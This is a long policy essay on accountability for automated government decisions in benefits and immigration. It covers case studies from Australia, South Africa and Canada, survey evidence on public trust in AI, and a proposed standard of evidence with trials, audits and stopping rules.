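Ruth, the hospital cleaner whose two weeks' pay the program counted as one week's income, first needs to know that software was involved. Otherwise she may assume that an official considered her claim and found a problem with it. She then needs a reason specific enough to contest, such as the income figure the program used.

If she were already receiving the allowance, she would also need the payments to continue during the dispute. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an agency must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments, because a person with no other income would have nothing to live on while waiting. In *Mathews* it declined to extend this protection to disability insurance, partly because those payments don't depend on financial need. An agency that keeps paying during a dispute may never recover the money from people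 who lose.

Ruth's appeal must go to somebody who can consider her payslips and replace the decision. An official who only reruns the program on the same bank data will refuse her again. Once she wins, the agency should search its records for other claimants whose employers pay them every two weeks, because the program has probably miscounted their income too. Ruth may also need compensation for losses that back pay doesn't cover, such as the cost of moving after an eviction.

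### Mr D's bridging visa

The Commonwealth Ombudsman describes a case in which nearly all of this failed. Mr D, a foreign citizen living in Australia with his wife and two children, applied for a protection visa, and the Department of Home Affairs refused it. He appealed to a tribunal, which set the refusal aside and sent his application back to the department. While he waited, he held a bridging visa that let him stay and work.

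Three months later, a second division of the tribunal, which was dealing with his family's applications, found that it had no power to consider Mr D's own case because the first division had already decided it. The department recorded this finding without the reason. Its system then treated Mr D as someone who had never made a valid appeal, and in October 2023 it automatically and unlawfully cancelled his bridging visa. Testing the program's rules would probably not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in the record.

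The department told Mr D that it had cancelled the visa, but it never explained how the mistake had happened. His lawyer sent it the tribunal's decision, which proved the mistake. The department told him to apply for a new bridging visa instead of checking. It refused his first application on the false ground that he had no valid protection claim pending. It refused the second because the cancellation, which the department had failed to revoke, was still in place.

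Nothing protected the family's income in the meantime. Mr D's employer had suspended him because he no longer had a visa, and he and his wife told the department that they had no money coming in. The department replied that it couldn't review a decision once it had made one, and that he should stop making new complaints. He could complain and reapply, but for more than two months he reached nobody willing to check whether the record was right. His third application succeeded, and the department told him that it had corrected his visa status and trusted that this resolved the matter.

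The department didn't apologise or mention compensation. Australia has a discretionary scheme for people harmed by defective administration. When the Ombudsman asked whether the department had considered it, the department answered that Mr D had not applied and that its website had information about the scheme. The Ombudsman thought an agency that knows it has caused hardship should tell the person about the scheme directly.

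In September 2025, almost two years after the cancellation, the Ombudsman published six recommendations, and the department agreed to them all. It promised to apologise, explain how to claim compensation, and review its record-keeping and its safeguards for automated decisions. The Ombudsman did not expressly recommend a search for other people whose tribunal results the department had recorded in the same incomplete way. One complaint isn't enough to tell whether there are any, but the department could find out by comparing its past automatic cancellations with the tribunal's decisions.

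### Reasons that a person can contest

In California, a household that loses its food benefits receives a letter called a notice of action. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) write in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* that this letter is often the only account of the decision that people outside the agency can see. They used a language model to help translate the state's eligibility rules into logical form, then built software to check whether the reason an agency gave would legally justify its decision. They applied it to 50 appeal cases and found reasons that seemed complete to a reader but did not satisfy the rules.

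Suppose an agency refuses a woman food benefits "because you are a student". The rules exempt some students, including many who work at least 20 hours a week, so the agency hasn't justified the refusal unless it also found that no exemption applied. The refusal may still be correct, even if the explanation is inadequate. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla studied only cases that people had appealed, and had to reconstruct the agency's reasons from the appeal rulings, so their results can't show how common defective reasons are.

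The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used the personal data to reach that result. A complicated formula would not be enough. A better explanation might show how different data would have changed the outcome.

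Ruth could use an explanation of that kind. If the agency told her that it would have approved her claim had her weekly income been below $500, she would see at once that it had the wrong figure. The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

However, like Article 22, this right mainly covers decisions made solely by software. The EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision, even if an official made the decision. Like the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, this right doesn't cover software that follows hand-written rules, and benefit claimants may have to wait until December 2027 to use it.

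A predictive score is harder to contest than an income figure. Citron and Pasquale (2014) argued in *The Scored Society* that people need a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on scores that miscategorize them. But if an agency tells a claimant that people with her history of addresses often hide earnings, this may be accurate about other people, and no document will disprove it. She can only offer evidence about herself, so the agency has to ask for that evidence and be willing to set the score aside.

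### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced during the pandemic in 2020, pays about 8.5 million adults R370 (about US$23) a month. The income limit is R624 a month. Under regulations from April 2022, people could apply only online, and the social security agency, SASSA, checked their means against government databases and their bank accounts. If the two conflicted, SASSA relied on the bank check. Rejected applicants could appeal, but only online and without submitting new evidence, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

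Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) gives the example of an unemployed person whose relatives pay money into her account for an aunt's funeral. A check of her bank account shows the deposit but not its purpose, so SASSA refuses her the grant. Without new evidence, she can't prove on appeal that the money went to the undertaker.

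Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules. On 23 January 2025 the High Court judge Leonard Twala ruled for them. He struck down the bank test, the regulation on database checks and the ban on new evidence, and ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices. He held that "income" means money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, so a one-off gift doesn't count. The government had already conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow.

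Twala agreed that the state needs safeguards against fraud and waste, but ruled that it could not use them to save money by excluding eligible people. He also ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit. That order concerns the policy and would apply even if officials read every bank statement by hand.

Nobody has measured how many people the checks wrongly excluded. The two organisations cited researchers who estimated in 2021 that the system falsely rejected 35 per cent of eligible claimants. The estimate is rough because the researchers based it on the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, and did not reinvestigate rejected cases. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that at the appeal hearing the organisations pointed to a 33 per cent error rate in the databases and a 99 per cent rejection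 rate for appeals.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. According to allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, the state's lawyers acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have their information corrected. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on new evidence. The lawyers also argued that the system has about 15 million people on it, and that replacing the automated process with officials would cause "administrative paralysis".

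That argument is stronger, but it applies to reviewing everyone. If officials spent 15 minutes a month on each of 15 million people, SASSA would need about 25,000 full-time staff. About 6.5 million people on the system don't receive the grant. If one in ten of them appealed each month with new evidence, SASSA would need about 1,100 staff to hear the appeals at the same pace. That would still be expensive for a grant of $23 a month, so SASSA would have good reason to accept simple proof, such as a funeral invoice, without a full hearing.

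The court reserved judgment, and the government is delaying its plans for a permanent basic income until the court rules, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. In South Africa an appeal normally suspends the order being appealed. When the case was heard, SASSA was still taking applications online and checking bank accounts every month, so the people who had won in January 2025 had not yet benefited much from the ruling.

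### Canada's visa triage

Canada discloses much more about its software than most governments do, so it is a good test of how much disclosure helps. Its immigration department, IRCC, uses a model to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. Like IRCC's tool for visa extensions, the model can approve eligibility but never refuses anyone. IRCC has published an impact assessment of the system and a review by the National Research Council, a government research body.

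*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The review praises the model as transparent. The model is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, and IRCC kept it rather than using a more complex one because it is easier to explain. But the assessment gives few details about which facts the model uses or how sorting affects a person's wait. Only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long answer, and IRCC has withheld many of the supporting documents, such as those on bias testing, from the public.

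Applicants tried to work out the criteria from one another's cases. One wrote that Canada had refused a friend a transit visa because his finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". The friend had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours, and the writer asked whether that was too little. Others tried to estimate their wait from a published processing time that had risen from about 210 days to more than 390.

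Das and colleagues conclude that IRCC's disclosures serve auditors better than applicants. The posts support this, although only about 5 per cent of the roughly 3,200 they collected concerned visitor visas, and people who post on Reddit may have had more trouble than most. The posts also provide little evidence about the model itself. An officer refused the transit visa, so the friend could not have learned how much money he needed from the whole decision tree, even if it had been published, but the officer could have told him in one sentence.

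An applicant may also wait months longer if the model classes the application as complex, but there is no refusal to appeal and no letter giving a reason. One woman on Reddit wanted her parents with her when she gave birth in November, so a visa in January would have been no use to her. The impact assessment rates the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". IRCC could offer some remedy by telling people they are in the slower queue and letting them ask an officer to look at an urgent case.

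### Why few appeals don't show few errors

A small number of appeals does not show that an agency's decisions are sound, though agencies sometimes cite it as evidence. Suppose two agencies each refuse 10,000 claims. The first gets 2,000 of them wrong, but its letters are vague and only 2 per cent of the people wrongly refused appeal, producing 40 appeals. The second gets 200 wrong, but it explains its reasons clearly and half of the people wrongly refused appeal, producing 100. The first agency receives fewer appeals despite making ten times as many errors.

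The results of appeals can mislead as well. A 99 per cent rejection rate could mean that nearly all the original decisions were right, but an appeal body that can't consider new evidence would reject most appeals even if many of the decisions were wrong. A high success rate is just as hard to interpret, as the reviews of Australian aged care assessments showed. An agency can estimate its error rate by taking a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed and having officials with full powers decide them again.

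### When one person's appeal exposes a fault

Robodebt, which calculated welfare debts from averaged income, shows how an agency can lose appeals over a method and keep using it. In 2017, members of Australia's administrative tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal those rulings to the tribunal's next level, where decisions were normally public. It corrected the debts of the people who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income until late 2019.

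In 2023, the royal commission that investigated the scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations on departments' websites, and rules and algorithms open to independent experts. It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated systems, including for fairness and bias. Such a body could act on a fault that affects thousands of people without waiting for each of them to appeal.

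The government accepted both recommendations, at least in principle, and began consulting on a framework in late 2024. iTnews reports that it put the Attorney-General in charge of the work in 2026, so the framework was still unfinished three years after the commission. From 10 December 2026, a change to privacy law requires organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions for which they use software and personal information. This will help lawyers and journalists more than claimants, few of whom read a privacy policy before they are refused.

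Agencies have been slow to disclose even basic facts about their use of automation. In January 2026 Australia's information commissioner published a review of the websites of 23 agencies that are legally allowed to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they did so, and nine others mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. None had published a policy on how it used the technology.

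Public registers of algorithms are meant to fill this gap. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020, the Netherlands followed with a national one in 2022, and Britain made its transparency standard mandatory for central government departments in 2024. With a register, a campaigner can find out that a system exists and ask for its test results. But Ruth can't find out from a register that the system handled her claim, and an entry can be out of date, as Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check was. She also needs a letter stating that a program calculated her income, with the figure it used and the pay records behind it.

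### Secrecy and cost

Agencies object that disclosure helps people cheat, and they are right about some details. If a benefits agency announced that it investigates everyone who claims more than $600 a week in rent, some dishonest claimants would claim $599. The agency therefore has good reason to keep confidential the cut-offs and warning signs it uses to select cases, at least while it still uses them.

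The argument is much weaker for eligibility rules. If Ruth learns how the program counts a week's income, she can use that only to apply correctly or to notice an error. An agency can also reveal that a system exists, what it is for and how often it is wrong without helping anyone evade it. Naming the records the system checks carries some risk, because a person with undeclared earnings might ask to be paid in cash, but people can't correct a record they don't know about. Once an investigation ends, the agency can usually tell the person which facts prompted it. An independent auditor can examine whatever stays secret.

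Secrecy can also make applications less reliable. Das and colleagues warn that Canadian applicants who have to guess the criteria may present their cases strategically or misrepresent facts, which gives officers more to verify and may slow later applications.

Review costs money too, and an agency with a fixed budget may have to take staff from the team that processes new claims. But refusing to review a decision also costs money. An official could have read the tribunal's ruling on Mr D in perhaps an hour, but the department instead processed three visa applications, answered several complaints and dealt with an Ombudsman's investigation. On a far larger scale, the Australian government agreed in its first Robodebt settlement to pay $112 million, including legal costs, on top of refunding the unlawful debts, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay victims another $475 million. Few faulty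 systems will cost that much, so an agency can't assume that every review will save more than it costs. When a review won't, the agency has to decide whether to pay for it anyway or leave the people it has wronged to bear the loss.

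## What evidence should come before public acceptance

Governments usually hope for public acceptance when they automate a service, so it matters what that acceptance is based on. An agency that explains its decisions, hears appeals and pays compensation gives people good reasons to trust it. But an agency may also win trust without doing any of this, perhaps by advertising how quickly its new system answers.

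### Trust and whether a system deserves it

Whether a system deserves public trust depends on whether it is lawful, how often it gets cases wrong, and what happens to the people it wrongs, not on whether people already trust it. Public acceptance is warranted if it rests on evidence that the system deserves it. If people's trust follows the evidence, they will trust the system less if it gets worse. Someone who trusts an accurate system because she liked the advertisement has been lucky, since the same advertisement would have persuaded her to trust a bad one. Distrust can also be mistaken. A man who never claims a benefit because a neighbour told him the computer refuses everybody may lose money he is entitled to.

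Andrews (2022), in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describes trust as a willingness to believe that an institution acts in good faith, with integrity and as expected. Much of what would justify that belief can be checked, such as whether the system is lawful and accurate and whether people can appeal. Official language often blurs the distinction between trust and what justifies it. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* criticises the EU's law for equating a system's trustworthiness with the acceptability of its risks.

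Raising trust is often easier than improving a system. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 British adults short descriptions of how the state handles tax, welfare claims and bail. Some described how officials do the work now, while others explained how AI could do it and stressed the benefits. People who read about the benefits trusted the government more, by half a point on average (3.71 against 3.21), even though the AI systems were hypothetical and nothing had improved. They also felt more strongly that the public was losing control.

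Other versions added a paragraph warning that the government might come to depend on AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it worked. People who read these versions had less trust than those who had read about officials. So an agency may lose trust by describing its system's weaknesses honestly and gain it by not mentioning them. The experiment slightly disadvantaged AI, because no version described the risks of leaving the work to officials, who can also be opaque and difficult to challenge.

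Adding a person to the process can also make it more popular without making it better. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, had 292 people choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from an equally accurate person on a prediction task. Participants chose the algorithm about two-thirds of the time, and the option to adjust its answers raised that share by 7 percentage points. But they were less likely to adjust the advice when it was least accurate, and the decisions became less accurate.

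Governments have reasons to want the public to trust an AI system whether or not it deserves that trust. The think-tank report *What the UK Thinks About AI*, from the Tony Blair Institute, argues that the British government's plans for growth depend on people trusting services that use AI. It also observes that people are more comfortable with AI when there are safeguards. If the safeguards work, a government that adds them to win trust will also make the system more trustworthy.

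### What claimants would accept

The most useful evidence about benefits comes from *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025), which reports surveys of 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first of three studies, 987 Americans, a fifth of them on welfare, considered 36 versions of the same choice. An official would take eight weeks to decide a claim, while an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5 to 30 per cent more claims. Participants marked their preference from 0 (definitely the official) to 100 (definitely the AI).

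On average, participants would accept an increase of 2.4 percentage points in wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants' answers were 5.9 points less favourable to AI than non-claimants'. About half of the participants were asked to answer as they thought the other group would, and non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points.

The second study covered 1,462 people in Britain, about half of whom received Universal Credit. The groups differed by 5.7 points. This time participants earned 3p for each guess about the other group that came within five points, but non-claimants still guessed 4.2 points too high. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were roughly right. Non-claimants did not guess measurably better if they had once claimed another benefit, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon. A minister who grew up on benefits may therefore be no better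 than his colleagues at judging what claimants want.

Some participants also learned that a claimant could appeal to a human official. The Max Planck Society's account of the research, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), reports that this slightly increased trust. The paper itself found no statistically significant effect on people's preferences, and its estimate is precise enough to make a large effect unlikely.

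In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants cared almost as much as non-claimants about wrongful rejections but gave speed only about half as much weight. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities that non-claimants don't recognise. A government that promotes a system mainly for its speed may therefore appeal most to people who aren't claimants.

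The gap between the groups is real but modest. When the AI and the official were equally fast and accurate, British respondents' answers had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, about five times the gap. If the answers in each group follow a bell curve with that spread, around 42 per cent of claimants are more favourable to AI than the average non-claimant. The study is good evidence that officials should ask claimants what they want, but it doesn't show that claimants as a group reject AI.

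### What the wider public says

In most experiments, people would rather have a human involved. Respondents in *Humans versus machines* found decisions made by a person and an algorithm together as acceptable as those made by a person alone, but found decisions made by an algorithm alone less acceptable. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment with a similar result for public administration.

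People also care about performance. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, had about 9,000 Americans choose between decision-makers for bail or bank loans, with error rates shown for each. When performance was equal, people chose the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points for bail and 4.3 for loans. But for bail, the algorithm would have had an even chance of being chosen if the defendants it released committed crimes at a rate 8 points lower than those the human released. People also mostly chose whichever type of decision-maker they thought did better in real life. So trust follows evidence to some extent, at least when researchers supply the figures and nobody has a reason to doubt them.

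The best national survey is Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), which questioned 3,513 people in the UK, drawn from a randomly recruited panel, in late 2024. Only 18 per cent had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for benefits. Forty-seven per cent thought this use beneficial and 59 per cent were concerned about it, up from 44 per cent two years earlier, though the size of the rise is uncertain because the two surveys had different samples. People said they would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation (72 per cent), a way to appeal (65 per cent) and information about how AI had decided their case (61 per cent). In a later poll by the institute, described in TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*, 89 per cent supported an independent AI regulator with powers of enforcement.

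Survey results on public acceptance depend heavily on the question. Britain's science and technology department questioned 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026, and 79 per cent were comfortable with the public sector using data to make better decisions and deliver services (DSIT, 2026). That question did not mention AI. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports a poll from around the same time in which 41 per cent said AI was dangerous and should not be used in the public sector. A minister could cite either figure as evidence of what the public thinks of an automated benefits system, although neither measures opinion of such a system.

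### What these answers cannot show

Surveys cannot show that a system works. They are also a weak guide to how people would react to a real system, especially when four in five respondents have never heard of the use they are asked about and have to form an opinion on the spot.

People's stated priorities can differ from their choices. In the bail experiment, 26 per cent of people said their top priority was fairness, which the researchers defined as equal rates of wrongful detention for white and minority defendants. Only 20 per cent named keeping wrongful detentions low. But when people chose between decision-makers, closing a 20-point gap between the races mattered no more to them than cutting both groups' rates by 3 points. They may have found it harder to act on fairness because they had to work out the gap themselves. Something similar may explain why 65 per cent of people say a right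 of appeal would reassure them, while telling British participants about one barely changed their preferences. An agency that judged its safeguards only by their effect on trust might drop the appeal, which would be a serious mistake because the appeal is there to get Ruth her money.

The choices a study offers people matter too. The claimant study never included an AI that made fewer mistakes than officials, so it can't show whether claimants would accept one. Its phrase "5 per cent more" was also ambiguous. If officials wrongly reject 10 claims in 100, it could mean 15 wrong rejections or 10.5. Survey results can also go out of date quickly. The first two of the claimant study's three surveys took place in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that people have since become less willing to let AI make decisions about matters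 such as loans and prisoners' release.

Real choices would be better evidence of trust. An agency could let claimants choose between an automated answer this week and an official's answer in six weeks, and record which they choose. But a claimant whose rent is due on Friday may take the quick answer whatever she thinks of the software, so her choice can reflect her circumstances more than her trust.

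### Whose acceptance counts

In 2020, Californians voted on a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. Opponents spent roughly $10 million on a campaign that portrayed the algorithms as discriminatory, and the plan lost, even though cash bail had long been unpopular in the state. Voters decided the question directly, but most of them were unlikely ever to face a bail judge, and those who were likely to face one had no separate say.

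A majority of the public can accept an automated benefits system that most claimants do not. Suppose a fifth of adults claim a benefit. If 60 per cent of the others accept the system and only 30 per cent of claimants do, 54 per cent of all adults accept it. The case for requiring claimants' own consent is that they bear the wrongful refusals and can't get the benefit elsewhere. Andrews stresses that people can't choose not to deal with government. We also can't rely on the majority to represent claimants' views, since non-claimants misjudged those views even when paid to be accurate. Abiri gives some support to requiring claimants' consent, because he ties legitimacy to the beliefs of those subject to a power.

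The reply is that an elected government may decide how to run a benefit that everyone pays for. Taxpayers have no veto over tax audits, and few people think suspects should have to consent to the methods police use to find them. Claimants also stand to gain from errors in their favour. It is hard to say who could consent for them, because claimants change from year to year and people the system wrongly turned away are not claimants at all. A veto would protect the existing process even if tired officials make more mistakes than an automated system would. Abiri's argument supports this reply, since it would place rule-making in institutions that the community already recognises, which in a democracy usually include the legislature.

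The reply is a good enough argument against a veto, but it justifies only systems that elected representatives have knowingly approved. Australia's parliament never approved income averaging, and Amsterdam's councillors learned of Smart Check late. A majority also cannot waive an individual's right to a lawful decision. In a fair arrangement, the agency would ask a proper sample of claimants which errors they fear, test for those errors and publish the results before the legislature decides. Claimants would then influence what counts as evidence, even if the legislature voted against their wishes.

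### What a sceptical citizen could ask for

Someone undecided about a system could reasonably ask for seven kinds of evidence. Andrews poses similar questions for designers, such as how anyone would audit a decision and how a person would challenge it. The table adds who should answer each question and what should count as failing.

| Evidence | What it would show | Who should produce it | Failure before launch | Failure a year later |
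|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The law allows software to take each step | Agency lawyers, with a published outside opinion | A step has no legal authority | The law has changed but the software has not |
| Comparison with current practice | The change is an improvement | The agency, following a plan published in advance | No comparison, or more people wrongly refused | The improvement has disappeared |
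| Error rates by group | Who bears the mistakes | The agency, for groups that claimants helped to choose | A group does worse than it did with officials | A gap has opened or widened |
| Quality of human review | Reviewers correct wrong outputs | Outside testers, using files with known answers | Reviewers correct fewer than the agreed share | They now correct fewer than they did |
| Appeals and corrections | The agency puts mistakes right | The appeal body and the agency | Appeals can't consider new evidence | Known faults remain, or repayment is late |
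| Independent audit | The agency's figures are true | An auditor whom the agency neither chooses nor pays | The auditor can't reproduce decisions | The agency has ignored the findings |
| Stopping rule | The agency will act on bad results | The agency's head, who signs it | It has no figure or no named person | A result broke the rule and the system kept running |

### The list applied to Ruth's allowance

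Suppose the agency that pays the hardship allowance receives 100,000 claims a year and takes six weeks to decide each one. It buys software that would approve straightforward claims by itself and recommend refusing others, but an official would make every refusal. Most claimants would have an answer in a week.

The agency's lawyers confirm that the Act lets software approve claims. According to the outside opinion, though, officials couldn't use the discretion the Act gives them, because the refusal screen has no place to record serious hardship. No error rate can make up for that, and the agency has to change the screen first.

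The agency next tests its reviewers by mixing 100 wrong refusals and 100 right ones into their ordinary work. It had promised that they would correct at least 50 of the wrong ones, but they correct 30. The agency then gives them more time and shows them the payslips, and in a second test they correct 60.

The agency now randomly assigns 8,500 claims to officials working in the old way and 8,500 to the new process. Experienced officials from outside the team decide all the refusals again, without knowing which process produced them. By their count, the old process wrongly refused 340 people and the new one 272, a fifth fewer. But among people with irregular pay, a group that claimants had asked the agency to check, wrongful refusals doubled from 51 to 102. If the agency leaves irregular pay to officials and uses the software for everyone else, it can expect about 221 wrongful refusals in every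 8,500 claims, fewer than with either process alone.

A trial of that size has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an overall improvement as large as this one, and it is not very expensive to run. If a little over a fifth of claims end in refusal, there are about 3,700 refusals to decide again. At half an hour each, that is roughly a year's work for one official. The agency also needs a smaller sample of approvals, to check that it is not reducing wrongful refusals by paying everybody.

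The auditor picks 200 closed cases at random and tries to reproduce each result from the agency's records. The Commonwealth Ombudsman doubted that outside experts could do this for Australia's aged care tool. Andrews also suggests letting anyone try the rules. A welfare adviser could enter $920 every two weeks and see whether the program counts it as $460 a week. This would cost the agency little and would have caught Ruth's problem before she applied.

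A year after launch, 1,000 people have appealed against a refusal and 450 have won. About 20,000 other refusals went unchallenged. The auditor has had 2,000 of those decided again, and 240 (12 per cent) were wrong. That suggests the agency wrongly refused about 2,400 people who never appealed. Adding the 450 successful appeals gives roughly 2,850 wrong refusals, close to the 2,600 that the trial predicted, so the system is performing more or less as promised. But the agency still owes money to thousands of people and doesn't know who most of them are. If a third of the 240 errors came from housing records that still listed a former partner, the agency can find every refusal based on such a record and correct the wrong ones. If it publishes the 12 per cent figure without correcting the errors, it fails on corrections, however accurate the software is.

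The stopping rule has to allow for chance. Suppose the auditor checks 500 unchallenged refusals each quarter, and the agency's head has agreed to suspend the software's part in refusals if more than 90 are wrong. If the true error rate is still about 13 per cent, as predicted from the trial, chance will almost never trigger the rule. If the rate has risen to 20 per cent, the rule will trigger about six times in seven. The rule also works only if someone can take over the decisions. An agency that has dismissed the officials who used to decide these claims can't switch the system off without leaving people unpaid, and this kind of dependence lowered trust in the British experiment.

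### Officials have not had to meet this standard

Defenders of automation can object that no agency ever ran a randomised trial of its officials, and that few agencies know how often their officials are wrong about people with irregular pay. This objection is stronger than it may seem, because people can be harmed while evidence is being gathered. In the invented agency, officials wrongly refuse 4,000 people a year and the partly automated process would wrongly refuse 2,600, so each year spent gathering evidence leads to 1,400 avoidable wrongful refusals.

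But the agency knows about those 1,400 people only because it ran the trial. Without it, the agency might have used the software for everybody and doubled wrongful refusals among people with irregular pay. The trial also measured the officials, so it held them and the software to the same standard. If officials do badly, that is a reason to change how they work and may be a reason to replace them. Officials already face scrutiny, since they need legal authority, have supervisors and are subject to appeals.

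Software also warrants more evidence in advance than human officials do. If one official in a hundred misreads fortnightly pay, about 1 per cent of the people paid that way are harmed, and a colleague may notice. A program with the same error gets every such claim wrong from the first day. Software is also much easier to test beforehand, because it can process 10,000 old files overnight.

The amount of evidence should still depend on what the software can do to people. Software that only approves claims can't wrongly refuse anyone, so most of what the table lists matters less. The agency would need legal authority, regular checks on approvals, a rule for when to stop, and a way to monitor how long everyone else waits. It could start automatic approvals while the trial of refusals continues, and many people would get their money five weeks sooner.
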